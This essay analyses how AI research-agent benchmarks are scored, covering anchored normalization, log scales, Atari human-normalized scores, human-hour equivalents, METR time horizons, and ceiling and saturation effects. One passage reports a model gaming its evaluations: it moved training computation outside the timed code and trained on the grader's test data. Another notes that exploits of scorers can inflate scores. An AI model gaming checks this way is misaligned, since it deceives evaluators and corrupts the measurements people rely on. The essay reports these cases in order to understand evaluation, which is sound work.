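With linear scoring, P leads overall. P's kernel removes 80 of the 90 milliseconds between the baseline and the reference, so Q's kernel scores only 0.17 higher despite being four times faster. With logarithmic scoring, the same fourfold difference is worth 0.60, which puts Q ahead overall.

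In the last row, both agents' results are unchanged, but the person who wrote the loss reference was less skilled, or stopped earlier, and reached only 2.6. Both agents now look far better than the reference. P benefits more because the loss task is the one it is good at, so it moves back into first place.

The arithmetic behind this is short. When two agents' linear scores are subtracted, the baseline's own value cancels out, which leaves:

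P's lead on a task = (P's result − Q's result) ÷ (reference − baseline)

The gap between baseline and reference therefore implicitly weights each task, and a smaller gap makes the same difference between agents count for more. P's loss is 0.3 lower than Q's, which is worth 0.30 points when the gap is 1.0 and 0.75 when it is 0.4. Q's lead on the kernel is worth 0.60 under logarithmic scoring. The two leads are worth the same when the loss gap is about 0.5, so Q ranks first if the reference solution's loss is below about 2.5, and P ranks first otherwise.

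A weak baseline has the opposite effect. If the starting kernel had taken 1,000 milliseconds instead of 100, linear scoring would give P 0.99 and Q 1.01 on that task. The fourfold difference between their kernels would change the score by less than 0.02, so the task would hardly affect the ranking. A designer who makes the starting code slower, perhaps to leave agents more room to improve it, can unintentionally remove most of the task's influence.

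### Hidden weights in actual suites

AutoLab's average weights every task equally, but the same speedup adds much more to the score on some tasks than on others. In one task, the agent speeds up a program that merges sorted database files, and the reference solution is 2.4 times as fast as the baseline. In another, it speeds up a Fourier transform, a standard calculation in signal processing, and the reference is 10,000 times as fast. Halving the running time adds 0.39 to the score on the merging task and 0.04 on the Fourier task.

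This affected the published results. In their best runs on the Fourier task, ten of the eleven main models beat the reference, with scores between 0.52 and 0.60. The fastest of those ten programs was about four times as fast as the slowest but scored only 0.08 higher. On the merging task, the fastest was only 1.7 times as fast as the slowest but scored 0.30 higher.

Weighting tasks this way makes sense if equally good experts worked equally hard on both references, because large speedups must then be easier to find on the Fourier task and each halving should earn less. But a large gap can also come from a single well-known idea. The standard fast algorithm needs about 2,000 times fewer steps than direct calculation for a signal of this length. An agent that already knows the algorithm may find the next halving as hard as a halving on any other task, but AutoLab still gives that halving a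 tenth of the credit.

Small differences between averages are hard to interpret for the same reason. The research method in *AIM* beat its strongest rival by an average of 1.6 percentage points across five of AutoLab's system-optimization tasks. An eight-point lead on one task and ties on the other four would produce the same average. Eight points requires a 1.4-fold speedup on the attention task but a 4.4-fold speedup on the Fourier task.

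In MLRC-Bench, Zhang and colleagues report both normalized scores and each agent's improvement over the baseline as a percentage of the baseline's result. Of the five models they compared, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first by average percentage improvement, with 31.9% against 25.0% for gemini-exp-1206. By normalized score, Claude ranks last at −5.2 and Gemini ranks first at 9.3.

Two tasks account for most of the difference. The first is to find the hidden phrases that make a sabotaged model write malicious code, and the second is to make a model forget part of its training data. Claude improved on the baseline by 248% on the first task and did 59% worse than the baseline on the second. The top human improved on the baselines by 621% and 62%. Dividing Claude's results by the human's gives +40% and −95%, so Claude's loss on the second task is now larger than its gain on the first.

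| | Hidden phrases | Forgetting data | Average over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, change from baseline | +248% | −59% | 31.9% |
| Top human, change from baseline | +621% | +62% | 280.7% |
| Claude, normalized score | 39.9 | −94.7 | −5.2 |

The normalized scores seem fairer here. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the baseline for finding hidden phrases does little better than guessing, so large percentage gains on it are easy to achieve. But Claude's last place still depends almost entirely on the forgetting task, without which Gemini would lead by only 9.9 to 9.7.

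Scores from the two scales are also easy to mix up because they look alike. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MLRC-Bench*, a database entry on the benchmark, includes both kinds of number, "each on its own scale," and ranks seven agents by an average. To within rounding, all seven averages match the mean of the agent's normalized average and its average percentage improvement. Gemini ranks first with 0.171, halfway between its 9.3% and 25.0% on those two measures. The combined number is neither a share of the gap nor an improvement over the baseline, and it puts Claude second.

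Some designers try to limit these effects. *AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well agents tune the settings of machine-learning programs, keeps every score between −1 and 1 because tasks with a small gap would otherwise have too much influence. This prevents extreme scores, but a small gap still magnifies differences between agents within those limits.

### The machine and the expert

An anchor measured in seconds depends on the computer used to measure it. Xu and colleagues call their speed anchors "sandbox-dependent" and calibrated them for the machines they used, including a workstation with a 16-core AMD processor. If another laboratory ran AutoLab on a computer half as fast and kept the published anchors, the score of a program as good as the reference would fall from 0.50 to 0.46 on the Fourier task. On the merging task, it would fall from 0.50 to 0.11, because the reference is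 only 2.4 times as fast as the baseline.

The laboratory can avoid this by timing the baseline and the reference again on its own machine. If everything runs half as fast there, the slowdown cancels out. It may not cancel completely if the new machine is, for example, slower at arithmetic but just as fast at fetching data from memory, because the baseline, the reference and the agent's program may divide their time differently between the two.

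Scores also depend on the hardware that runs the agent, and no choice of baseline and reference solution corrects for this. METR notes that because the time limit was fixed, DeepSeek-V3's RE-Bench results were sensitive to how quickly an outside company's servers generated the model's text.

The reference also depends on who wrote it and how long they worked. RE-Bench's came from the task designers, MLRC-Bench's from competition winners, and AutoLab's from the researchers and engineers who contributed its tasks. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* instead uses the result a standard optimization algorithm achieves from the same starting point with the same budget. In *CO-Bench* (2025), a set of problems such as scheduling and routing, a score of 1 means matching the best solution known from earlier research. For a separate comparison with human experts, its creators wrote solutions themselves in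 about as much time as the agents had. An agent can therefore beat the human solution to a problem and still score below 1.

Even within one suite, references can be of different kinds. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of engineering tasks, some upper anchors are estimates of what is attainable, and two are targets that the task authors set. Its designers warn that some anchors may be out of reach and that agents may exceed others, so the scores compare the remaining room for improvement "only roughly".

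One AutoLab task shows how much a score depends on the choice of baseline and reference. The agent trains a language model from scratch and is scored on the model's perplexity, where lower is better. In the task description, the baseline is about 95 and the reference is about 23, but the scoring table uses 25 and 18. A perplexity of 23 would score 1.0 with the first pair and 0.29 with the second, while a perplexity of 30 would score 0.90 and 0.

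### The Atari precedent

AI researchers had the same problem with video games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) introduced a collection of games for the Atari 2600, a 1977 console, as a test for learning programs. Points in one game aren't comparable to points in another, so the researchers tried several ways to combine the scores.

The researchers first used a single reference score, dividing each program's score by that of an agent that pressed buttons at random. Random play scores almost nothing in Freeway, so programs that scored 10 to 20 points there got normalized scores in the thousands. In Asteroids, no learning program got a normalized score above 1. The researchers then used two reference scores per game, the worst and best results of 37 very simple strategies. This brought most games into a similar range, but a single game, Zaxxon, still made one learning method look dramatically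 better than the others on average.

They also considered using human players as anchors and saw problems with it. People often play without trying to maximize their score, and they know things about the world that a program has to learn. Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind later published a professional game tester's scores anyway, and these became the standard. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) gives the usual formula, in which random play scores 0 and the human scores 1:

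human-normalized score = (agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

The gap between random and human play varies widely from game to game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists average scores of 12.1 for the human tester and 0.1 for random play in Boxing, and 14.6 and −20.7 in Pong. A perfect game is worth 100 points in Boxing and 21 in Pong. A flawless program therefore scores 833% of human level in Boxing but only 118% in Pong, so Boxing can contribute seven times as much to the program's average.

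*The Reactor* (2017) makes this criticism in general terms, saying that the average gives more weight to games that computers are good at and humans are bad at. Many researchers reported the median game instead, but the median ignores progress on very easy and very hard games. A program that scores 2,500 points in the difficult game Montezuma's Revenge gets no more credit than one that scores zero, because both are below the median. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) notes that developers can also raise the median by adjusting their programs for the games closest to it, even while the average stays poor.

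The choice of human mattered even more. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) applied the standard formula to human world records in 58 games. The median record was about 4,400% of the tester's level, and the average was about 99,300%. Rainbow, a well-known learning program, had a median of 200% and an average of 800%. It beat the tester in most games but was far below the best human players, so the paper proposed using the records as the upper anchor.

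RE-Bench scores can be misread in a similar way. Some of the benchmark's human experts also matched or beat the reference solution, so an agent that scores slightly above 1 has done very well but hasn't gone beyond what people can do.

### The case for anchors

Despite these weaknesses, anchored scores let an evaluator score a single agent without testing any others, and adding a new agent never changes the old scores. Neither is true when the tested models set the scale. In *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data-science competitions, the best model in each competition gets 1 and the worst gets 0. If two models are 80% and 90% accurate, they score 0 and 1. If a third model is then added and gets everything wrong, the first model's score rises from 0 to 0.89. As with rankings, a new model can also change the order of two models that have already been tested.

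Scores of this kind also don't measure absolute performance. The Arcade Learning Environment reports such scores too, and one program got a perfect 1.0 on the game Venture although none of the programs came close to a human's score.

Anchors can also stay the same for years. Researchers in 2026 still use Mnih and colleagues' human scores, so they can compare a new program with one from a decade ago, even if "human level" is a misleading name for the unit. Evaluators lose this advantage if they change the anchors. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the upper anchor is a stronger model that serves as a target, and the developers replaced it with better ones as their own model improved. They warn that averages are directly comparable only when calculated with the same anchors. Fixing the anchors when the task is built, as *Apodex Discovery* (2026) recommends, also prevents evaluators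 from seeing the results and then choosing anchors that favor a particular model.

The greatest advantage of anchored scores may be their transparency. The method consists of two numbers per task and a formula, so anyone who has them can check how much a ranking depends on them. Xu and colleagues published nearly everything needed to do this for AutoLab. They also report a head-to-head win rate, which depends much less on the anchors. Claude Opus 4.6 is far ahead on both measures, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro is ahead of GLM-5 on average score (0.45 to 0.43) and behind it on win rate (0.53 to 0.57).

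Another way to test the ranking is to double every published logarithmic score, which puts the reference at 1.0 on all 36 tasks. That scale is at least as natural as AutoLab's mixture of 0.5 and 1.0. Claude and Gemini 3.1 Pro keep the first two places, but GLM-5 again moves ahead of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, by 0.67 to 0.66. The results therefore support the claim that Claude was the best of these models at AutoLab's tasks, but they don't show whether GLM-5 or MiMo-V2.5-Pro was better.

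## Human working time as a common unit

Baselines and reference solutions don't show whether a score of 1 is as hard to reach on one task as on another. Some evaluators therefore replace each score with the number of hours a skilled person would need to reach it. An agent that made a kernel 200 times faster can then be compared with one that lowered a loss by 0.1. If a specialist would need eight hours to match the kernel result and twenty to match the loss result, the second agent did the bigger piece of work.

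Time equivalents don't depend on the unit used to score a task. Let *h*(*t*) be the score that a skilled person reaches after *t* hours. An agent that scores *s* has the time equivalent *t* for which *h*(*t*) = *s*. If the evaluator switches from loss to perplexity, the person's scores change in the same way as the agent's, so the two still match at the same number of hours. For the same reason, neither the constant that RE-Bench subtracts from its losses nor the gap between the baseline and the reference solution affects the time equivalent. But the evaluator needs to know how fast people progress on every task.

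### How people and agents progress over time

RE-Bench comes close to supplying such a curve, because its human experts worked on a task for eight hours and could score their progress along the way. Wijk and colleagues compared the average normalized scores of people and agents at different time budgets. The agents of late 2024 tended to get stuck, so one long run wasn't always the best use of their time. Wijk and colleagues therefore allowed agents to split a total budget into shorter independent runs, and counted only the best run. An agent with eight hours could, for example, make sixteen half-hour attempts. For people, a 32-hour budget meant the best of four eight-hour attempts.

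With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. Two hours of an agent's work therefore matched well over two hours of human work, but 32 hours matched far less than 32. An agent has a single equivalent in human time only if the evaluator fixes how long it may work and how many attempts it gets.

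The 32-hour comparison also changes what a human hour means, because it uses the best of four one-day attempts by different people. One person working for four days could build on earlier results, whereas the best of four attempts benefits from luck and from differences between people. The result therefore doesn't show what any one expert would have reached by the end of the fourth day.

Even within eight hours, the conversion is incomplete. Most human attempts fell short of the reference solution, so the median expert would have needed more than eight hours to reach a score of 1, if they could reach it at all. Wijk and colleagues could still average everyone's score at a given hour, but the result would depend partly on the units used for scoring. For example, scoring a task by running time instead of its logarithm would change the experts' average and an individual agent's score by different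 amounts, and so change the number of hours at which they match. A curve of median scores would avoid this problem.

Equal hours don't mean equal effort either. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer steps. An evaluator who gave agents and people the same amount of money instead of the same hours might get a different winner.

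An evaluator can also give a model and people about the same amount of time and rank the model among them, without estimating how many hours of human work its result was worth. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a test in which 57 people with experience in machine learning and biology had two to three hours to predict how well RNA sequences would work and to design better ones. The model had two hours of tool use and made eight attempts. Its average result was in the top tenth of human results on prediction and the top quarter on design, but the best person still beat it on both.

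### Anthropic's hour equivalences

The same system card attaches human hours to particular scores on a set of AI research tasks. Anthropic reports these results for three models:

| Task and measure | Time equivalents | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernel, best speedup | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours; 300× = 40 hours | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Time-series forecasting, mean squared error (lower is better) | Below 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
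| Language-model training, average speedup | Above 4× = 4 to 8 hours | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Training a four-legged robot, highest score | Above 12 = 4 hours | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Writing a compiler for a new language, complex tests passed | 90% = 40 hours | 69% | 66% | 77% |

Mythos Preview scored 0.65 on another group of internal tasks, which has a threshold of 0.6 but no equivalent in hours. On the tasks that do have equivalents in hours, the model passed every four-hour and eight-hour mark and two of the three 40-hour marks, missing the one for the compiler. Anthropic published the results to compare the model with its predecessors and did not base its safety decision on them.

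Under these equivalences, a fourfold speedup counts as one hour of human work on the kernel but four to eight hours on language-model training. A logarithmic score without anchors would give both speedups equal credit, although Anthropic considers the second much harder to achieve.

The equivalences also make the kernel scale highly nonlinear in human working time. A person takes eight hours to reach a 200-fold speedup and another 32 to reach 300-fold. Speedup rises by 28 points per hour between the one-hour and eight-hour marks, but by only about 3 points per hour between the eight-hour and 40-hour marks. The difference is larger when measured in doublings of speed. Going from 4-fold to 200-fold takes 5.6 doublings at 1.2 hours each, while going from 200-fold to 300-fold is only 0.6 of a doubling, at a rate of 55 hours per doubling.

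That may be a fair description of the work, since a programmer can remove obvious waste in a day and then spend weeks on the last improvements. But it makes the size of a model's lead depend heavily on which part of the scale it falls in. Opus 4.5's speedup was a third higher than Opus 4.6's, at 252-fold against 190-fold. In human working time, Opus 4.6's result is equivalent to just under eight hours and Opus 4.5's to between eight and 40. Linear interpolation between the eight-hour and 40-hour marks gives 25 hours for Opus 4.5, and interpolation with both scales logarithmic gives 20.

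For speedups above 300-fold, the time equivalent depends almost entirely on which line is extended. Mythos Preview's 399-fold speedup is equivalent to 72 hours of human work on the straight line and 125 hours on the logarithmic one. The equivalences therefore show only that its kernel corresponds to more than 40 hours of human work.

A model's place on the scale also depends on its scaffold, the software that surrounds it and gives it tools. Opus 4.6 got its 190-fold speedup with Anthropic's standard scaffold, which puts the model below the eight-hour mark. With an experimental scaffold it reached 427-fold, which puts it above the 40-hour mark.

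The other four tasks in the table each have only one mark, so converting a score to hours shows whether a model is above or below that mark, but not by how much. On language-model training, all three models passed the mark for four to eight hours. Mythos Preview's speedup was three times that of Opus 4.5, but both scores convert to "more than four to eight hours". To average hours across the suite, an evaluator would have to guess most of the values.

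The marks are round numbers, and one is a range, which suggests that they are expert estimates rather than averages of timed attempts. They also apply only if the agent does roughly the work a person would do. Mythos Preview sometimes avoided that work in ways Anthropic had not seen on these tasks before. On the training task, it moved the calculations into a function that ran outside the timed part of the program. On the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these runs and had people check every top-scoring run.

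### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure needs only one human time per task instead of a whole curve. Each task has a length, the time that skilled people take to complete it, and each run by an agent either passes or fails. The agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = α − β × log₂(*t*)

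Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the human time. Each agent has its own α, which is higher for more successful agents, and β, which sets how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power of α ÷ β. If α is 4.9, β is 0.7 and time is in minutes, the horizon is 2⁷, or 128 minutes. The same agent would have about an 80% chance of success on a 32-minute task and about a 20% chance on an 8.5-hour task.

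Research tasks such as RE-Bench's produce a continuous score, so METR has to choose a passing mark. For RE-Bench, it uses the average human score after about eight hours, and it treats eight hours as the length of each task. Changing how a task spaces its scores doesn't affect whether an agent passes, as long as the passing mark stays at the same level of performance. Rankings have the same advantage. With a passing mark, adding a new agent also can't change an old agent's result.

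A pass mark also discards most of what a continuous score records. An agent that barely beats the human average and one that doubles it both pass. A slight improvement can also raise the pass rate from 0% to 100% if it moves an agent's scores from always just below the mark to always just above it. Opus 4.6 has a 97% success rate on RE-Bench, compared with 62% for Opus 4.5 in the Stanford AIMS Lab compilation. That increase could reflect a large improvement, or a modest one that was enough to push scores on several tasks above the pass mark. Using several marks on each task, like Anthropic's three for the kernel, would preserve more of the difference.

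The horizon refers to the amount of human labor an AI can replace, not the length of time it can work on its own, as METR (2026) explained in a note on the measure's limitations. The labor has to consist of steps that follow one another. METR doesn't count a thousand independent one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Models soon reached the limits of this suite too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR reported a horizon of at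 least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR now labels every measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure in November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new tasks are more open-ended and that METR estimates they take people far longer than the original ones.

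### Few people and many estimates

METR's human times come from skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. These professionals know as little about each project as the agent does, so METR compares their hours to those of a new hire or freelance contractor. An engineer who already knew the code might finish a "two-hour" task much faster. Claims about replacing staff that are based on time horizons should account for that difference.

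Most tasks have had only a few human attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number at about four. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that long tasks more often have such estimates. The human times are therefore least reliable for the long tasks, which matter most for measuring the newest models' horizons.

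METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts and ignores the failures. If three people finish in two, four and eight hours and a fourth gives up after sixteen, the task counts as four hours long. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with failed attempts included, and they rose by 28% to 47%. It also tested what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another. The horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

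The estimated rate of progress is more reliable. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the slope of the trend stays the same. But the slope would change if the percentage error grew with task length. For example, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which would make the long tasks look too short and progress look too slow. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

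Horizons also depend on the statistical model. When METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, and those of earlier models changed less. The longest tasks in the suite that Nguyen and Fithian analyzed take people about 30 hours, so the upper limits of 66 hours for Opus 4.6 and 55 hours for Mythos Preview come from extending the fitted curve into a range where METR has no tasks.

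### When people and machines find different things hard

Even if measured perfectly, human working time would be a good scale of AI ability only if tasks that take people longer were also harder for AI. This is broadly true of METR's software tasks. But when Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models, they found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes. Outside that range, it rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

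A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both grew tenfold. Hours are a ratio scale for the length of human work, but equal ratios of hours don't always represent equal gains in AI ability. Nguyen and Fithian's revised curve predicts success better than METR's straight line does on tasks that weren't used to fit it. They warn that the relationship might flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than any in the suite.

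Tasks of the same length can also differ greatly in difficulty for the same model. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, far fewer tasks would show all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian saw the same pattern across the whole suite. When a model attempted a task several times, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if human time had determined its chances of success.

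The connection is weaker in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding that human time was only weakly related to AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically useful tasks. Tasks that require judgment are another problem. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of its November update, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. A scale in hours counts an hour spent choosing what to measure as equal to an hour spent speeding up a kernel, though the first may be much harder for a model.

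Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the difference is enormous in practice. He compared estimates based on METR's chart with the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the chart-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from Naam's method, since he had to infer horizons for recent models from their scores on a different index. But METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by an automatic test. A time horizon in hours applies to the kind of work in the suite. To use it for another kind of research, an evaluator needs to time people and test agents on that work too.

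## Ceilings, floors and results beyond the reference

A ceiling effect is a loss of information at the top of a scale, and a floor effect is the same loss at the bottom. In the Stanford AIMS Lab compilation, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 97% success rate on RE-Bench, so even a far better model could gain only three points. Ten models in the compilation have a success rate of exactly zero, including both GPT-2 and GPT-4o, a plainly more capable model from 2024. Normalized scores also have ceilings and floors, and so does any average of them.

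### Four kinds of ceiling

Some ceilings come from the metric. An agent can't answer more than 100% of the questions correctly or build a model with fewer than zero parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). In one AutoLab task, the agent trains a filter that decides which requests a chatbot should refuse, using as few parameters as possible. The baseline has 16,641 parameters, and the score is the share of them that the agent eliminates. Six of the eleven main models scored 0.99 in their best run, but a filter with anywhere from about 80 to 250 parameters gets that score after rounding. Such a task adds nearly the same amount to every strong agent's average, so their ranking depends on the other tasks.

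Other ceilings are physical or statistical, since a program can't run faster than its processor allows and a model's loss can't fall below the unpredictability of the text. Xu and colleagues asked agents to speed up SHA-256, a calculation that produces a fingerprint of a file. The best runs of four models all scored 0.46, or about 0.19 seconds, and no model did better. That looks like a hardware limit, but the reference solution is listed at 0.15 seconds. Perhaps the machine ran more slowly when it graded the agents, or a slightly faster method exists. If 0.46 is the limit, even a perfect agent could not average 1 over the whole suite.

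A scoring rule can also impose a ceiling. On AutoLab's task of speeding up a text-search program, a 16-fold speedup earns full marks. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1.00 over its three attempts, which shows only that its programs were at least about 16 times as fast as the baseline. Faster programs would not raise that average.

Finally, agents may pass the reference solution. AIRS-Bench is a suite of 20 tasks taken from machine-learning papers, with the best published result on each as its reference. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) report that their research agent beat that result on six tasks. If the scorer doesn't cap scores at the reference, then, unlike with the other ceilings, scores on those tasks can keep rising until they dominate the average.

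### Capped and uncapped averages

Suppose an older model has normalized scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 on three tasks. A newer model far exceeds the reference solution on two of them and improves slightly on the other.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Newer model, capped at 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| Newer model, uncapped | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.60 |

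With the cap, the average rises by 0.10, and each task contributes equally. Without the cap, it rises by 0.90, and 96% of the gain comes from the first two tasks.

Neither figure is the true improvement. The capped average would be 0.80 whether the newer model scored 1.01 or 100 on the first two tasks. The uncapped average reflects such differences, but it counts the rise from 0.9 to 2.4 on Task 1 as fifteen times the rise from 0.3 to 0.4 on Task 3. Nothing supports that weighting, because the designer calibrated the scale only between the baseline and the reference solution. Invalid solutions that exploit the scorer also tend to get extremely high scores, so people need to check the top results by hand before anyone relies on an uncapped average.

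A cap can affect rankings as well as the size of a gain. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested their agent on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a data-science site that awards bronze, silver and gold medals. After 24 hours, it had earned a medal of some kind in 72% of runs, while a rival called CobraAgent had earned one in 79%. Counting medals puts a cap at bronze, because a gold counts no more than a bronze. But AIRA2 won gold in 41% of runs and CobraAgent in 17%, and AIRA2's average position was also higher, at the 82nd percentile of human entrants against the 73rd. The difference in medals is small enough to be chance, unlike the difference in golds. (AIRA2 also had eight GPUs to CobraAgent's one, so this is not a fair contest between the two designs.)

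Medal counts also have a floor. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that an agent can climb from the 5th percentile to the 55th in a hard competition and get no credit, because neither result earns a medal.

### What a zero can mean

AutoLab sets a floor of zero on scores, which limits how much one very bad result can lower an average. MLRC-Bench has no such floor. Counting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's one very bad result there as zero would have raised its average from −5.2 to 8.3. But a floor also gives an agent that does serious damage the same score as one that changes nothing.

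Some AutoLab tasks also require a minimum improvement, such as 5% over the baseline on a data-compression task. An improvement of 4.9% scores 0 and one of 5% scores 0.09, so a small difference due to luck can determine whether a result looks like failure or progress.

Most of the information lost at the floor concerns why an agent failed. The eleven main models made 1,188 attempts at AutoLab's tasks, and 302 of them, about a quarter, scored zero. Xu and colleagues inspected all 302 and sorted them into four groups:

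- The agent never submitted a final solution, usually because it ran out of time.
- It submitted something wrong, incomplete or no better than the baseline, sometimes after giving up early.
- It broke a rule of the task, for example by using a forbidden function.
- Something outside its control failed, such as a server.

Only some of these zeros reflect inability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored zero on all four GPU tasks, but in nine of its twelve attempts it ran out of time after fewer than ten actions because it spent so long reasoning between them. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 0.24 on those tasks. Even Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero in all three attempts at the Fourier transform, the task on which the other ten models all beat the reference.

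The scaffold also affects scores here. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi K2.6 averaged 0.21 with a minimal scaffold and 0.64 with one that included instructions to keep optimizing and not submit the first working version. An agent can also stop early and still score well above zero. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 sped up language-model training 33-fold on average, compared with 51-fold for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of follow-up improvements, but its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7.

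A zero for a timeout is appropriate if the index is meant to measure what an agent achieves unsupervised in two hours, because poor time management is part of that result. But the zero is misleading if the aim is to measure what the model could do with better instructions.

### Replacing saturated tasks

Evaluators often respond to a ceiling by replacing the task. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied when a benchmark has reached that point. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems attainable. If the top models are indistinguishable but still far from that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a new kind of model may separate them again. Their index of saturation is

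saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

The index approaches 1 when chance alone could explain the gap between the top five models. By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks were highly saturated. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference, but benchmarks with more questions were less saturated.

The count of 29 depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to treat a test of *n* questions as if it had only √*n*, which they made to stop very large tests from dominating. Suppose the best model gets 95% on a 1,000-question test and the fifth-best gets 93%. The saturation index is then 0.89, which counts as highly saturated, but with the ordinary standard error it would be 0.03. When Akhtar and colleagues tried the ordinary error, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% stayed in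 the same one of the five saturation categories. The ordinary error can only lower the index, so 29 is a high estimate.

Saturation can also mean that models have mastered the task, as Akhtar and colleagues note. An index that drops the task no longer counts that mastery. Suppose a model scores 1 on three tasks and 0.4 on two others, averaging 0.76, and its successor improves to 0.5 on those two, averaging 0.80. If the evaluator drops the three saturated tasks, the averages become 0.40 and 0.50. The models look much weaker and progress looks two and a half times as fast, although no result has changed. The remaining tasks are also no longer a sample of AI research, because the evaluator has kept the ones that are hardest for current models.

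Anthropic's research tasks went through this process within five months. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped reporting tasks scored from 0 to 1 because they no longer separated recent models. In June, it reported the open-ended tasks and the one bounded task that still had room for improvement, writing a compiler. In September, it didn't run the suite and instead reported a newer test, CoBench, which gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages and asks for the root cause of a real problem that its engineers had solved.

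CoBench seems closer to daily research work than the older tasks, but it measures something different. Claude Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview on four of the five tasks reported in June, yet scored somewhat lower than Mythos Preview on an early version of CoBench. An index that switched from the older tasks to CoBench between those two models would have shown a decline.

Evaluators who drop a task also assume that later models will still be good at it. But Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 0.27 on AutoLab, down from 0.37 for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Evaluators can catch such declines by occasionally rerunning the tasks they dropped.

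### Harder references and open-ended scores

A harder reference solution gives strong agents room to improve. In one AutoLab task, the agent has to disable a small image classifier by changing as few of its stored bits as possible. A published method needs 40 changes, and if that had earned full marks, ten of the eleven main models would have tied at 1.0 in their best runs. Xu and colleagues gave full marks only for a single change, the fewest conceivable, and the models' best results ranged from 2 changes to 66. Using the limit as the reference works well when the designer knows it, but nobody knows the lowest achievable loss or the fastest possible kernel. A reference far out of reach also gives ordinary agents nearly the same score, close to zero.

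Another approach is to let scores rise indefinitely. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes AIRS-Bench as scoring each result by the logarithm of its distance from the best possible value. The worst result of any agent gets 0 and the best published result gets 1. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the worst agent got them all wrong and the best published result is 900 right. An agent with 990 right scores 2, and one with 999 right scores 3. This fits the common experience that the last errors are the hardest to remove. But going from 998 right to 999 then raises the score by 0.30, and a perfect result scores infinity, which makes the agent's average infinite.

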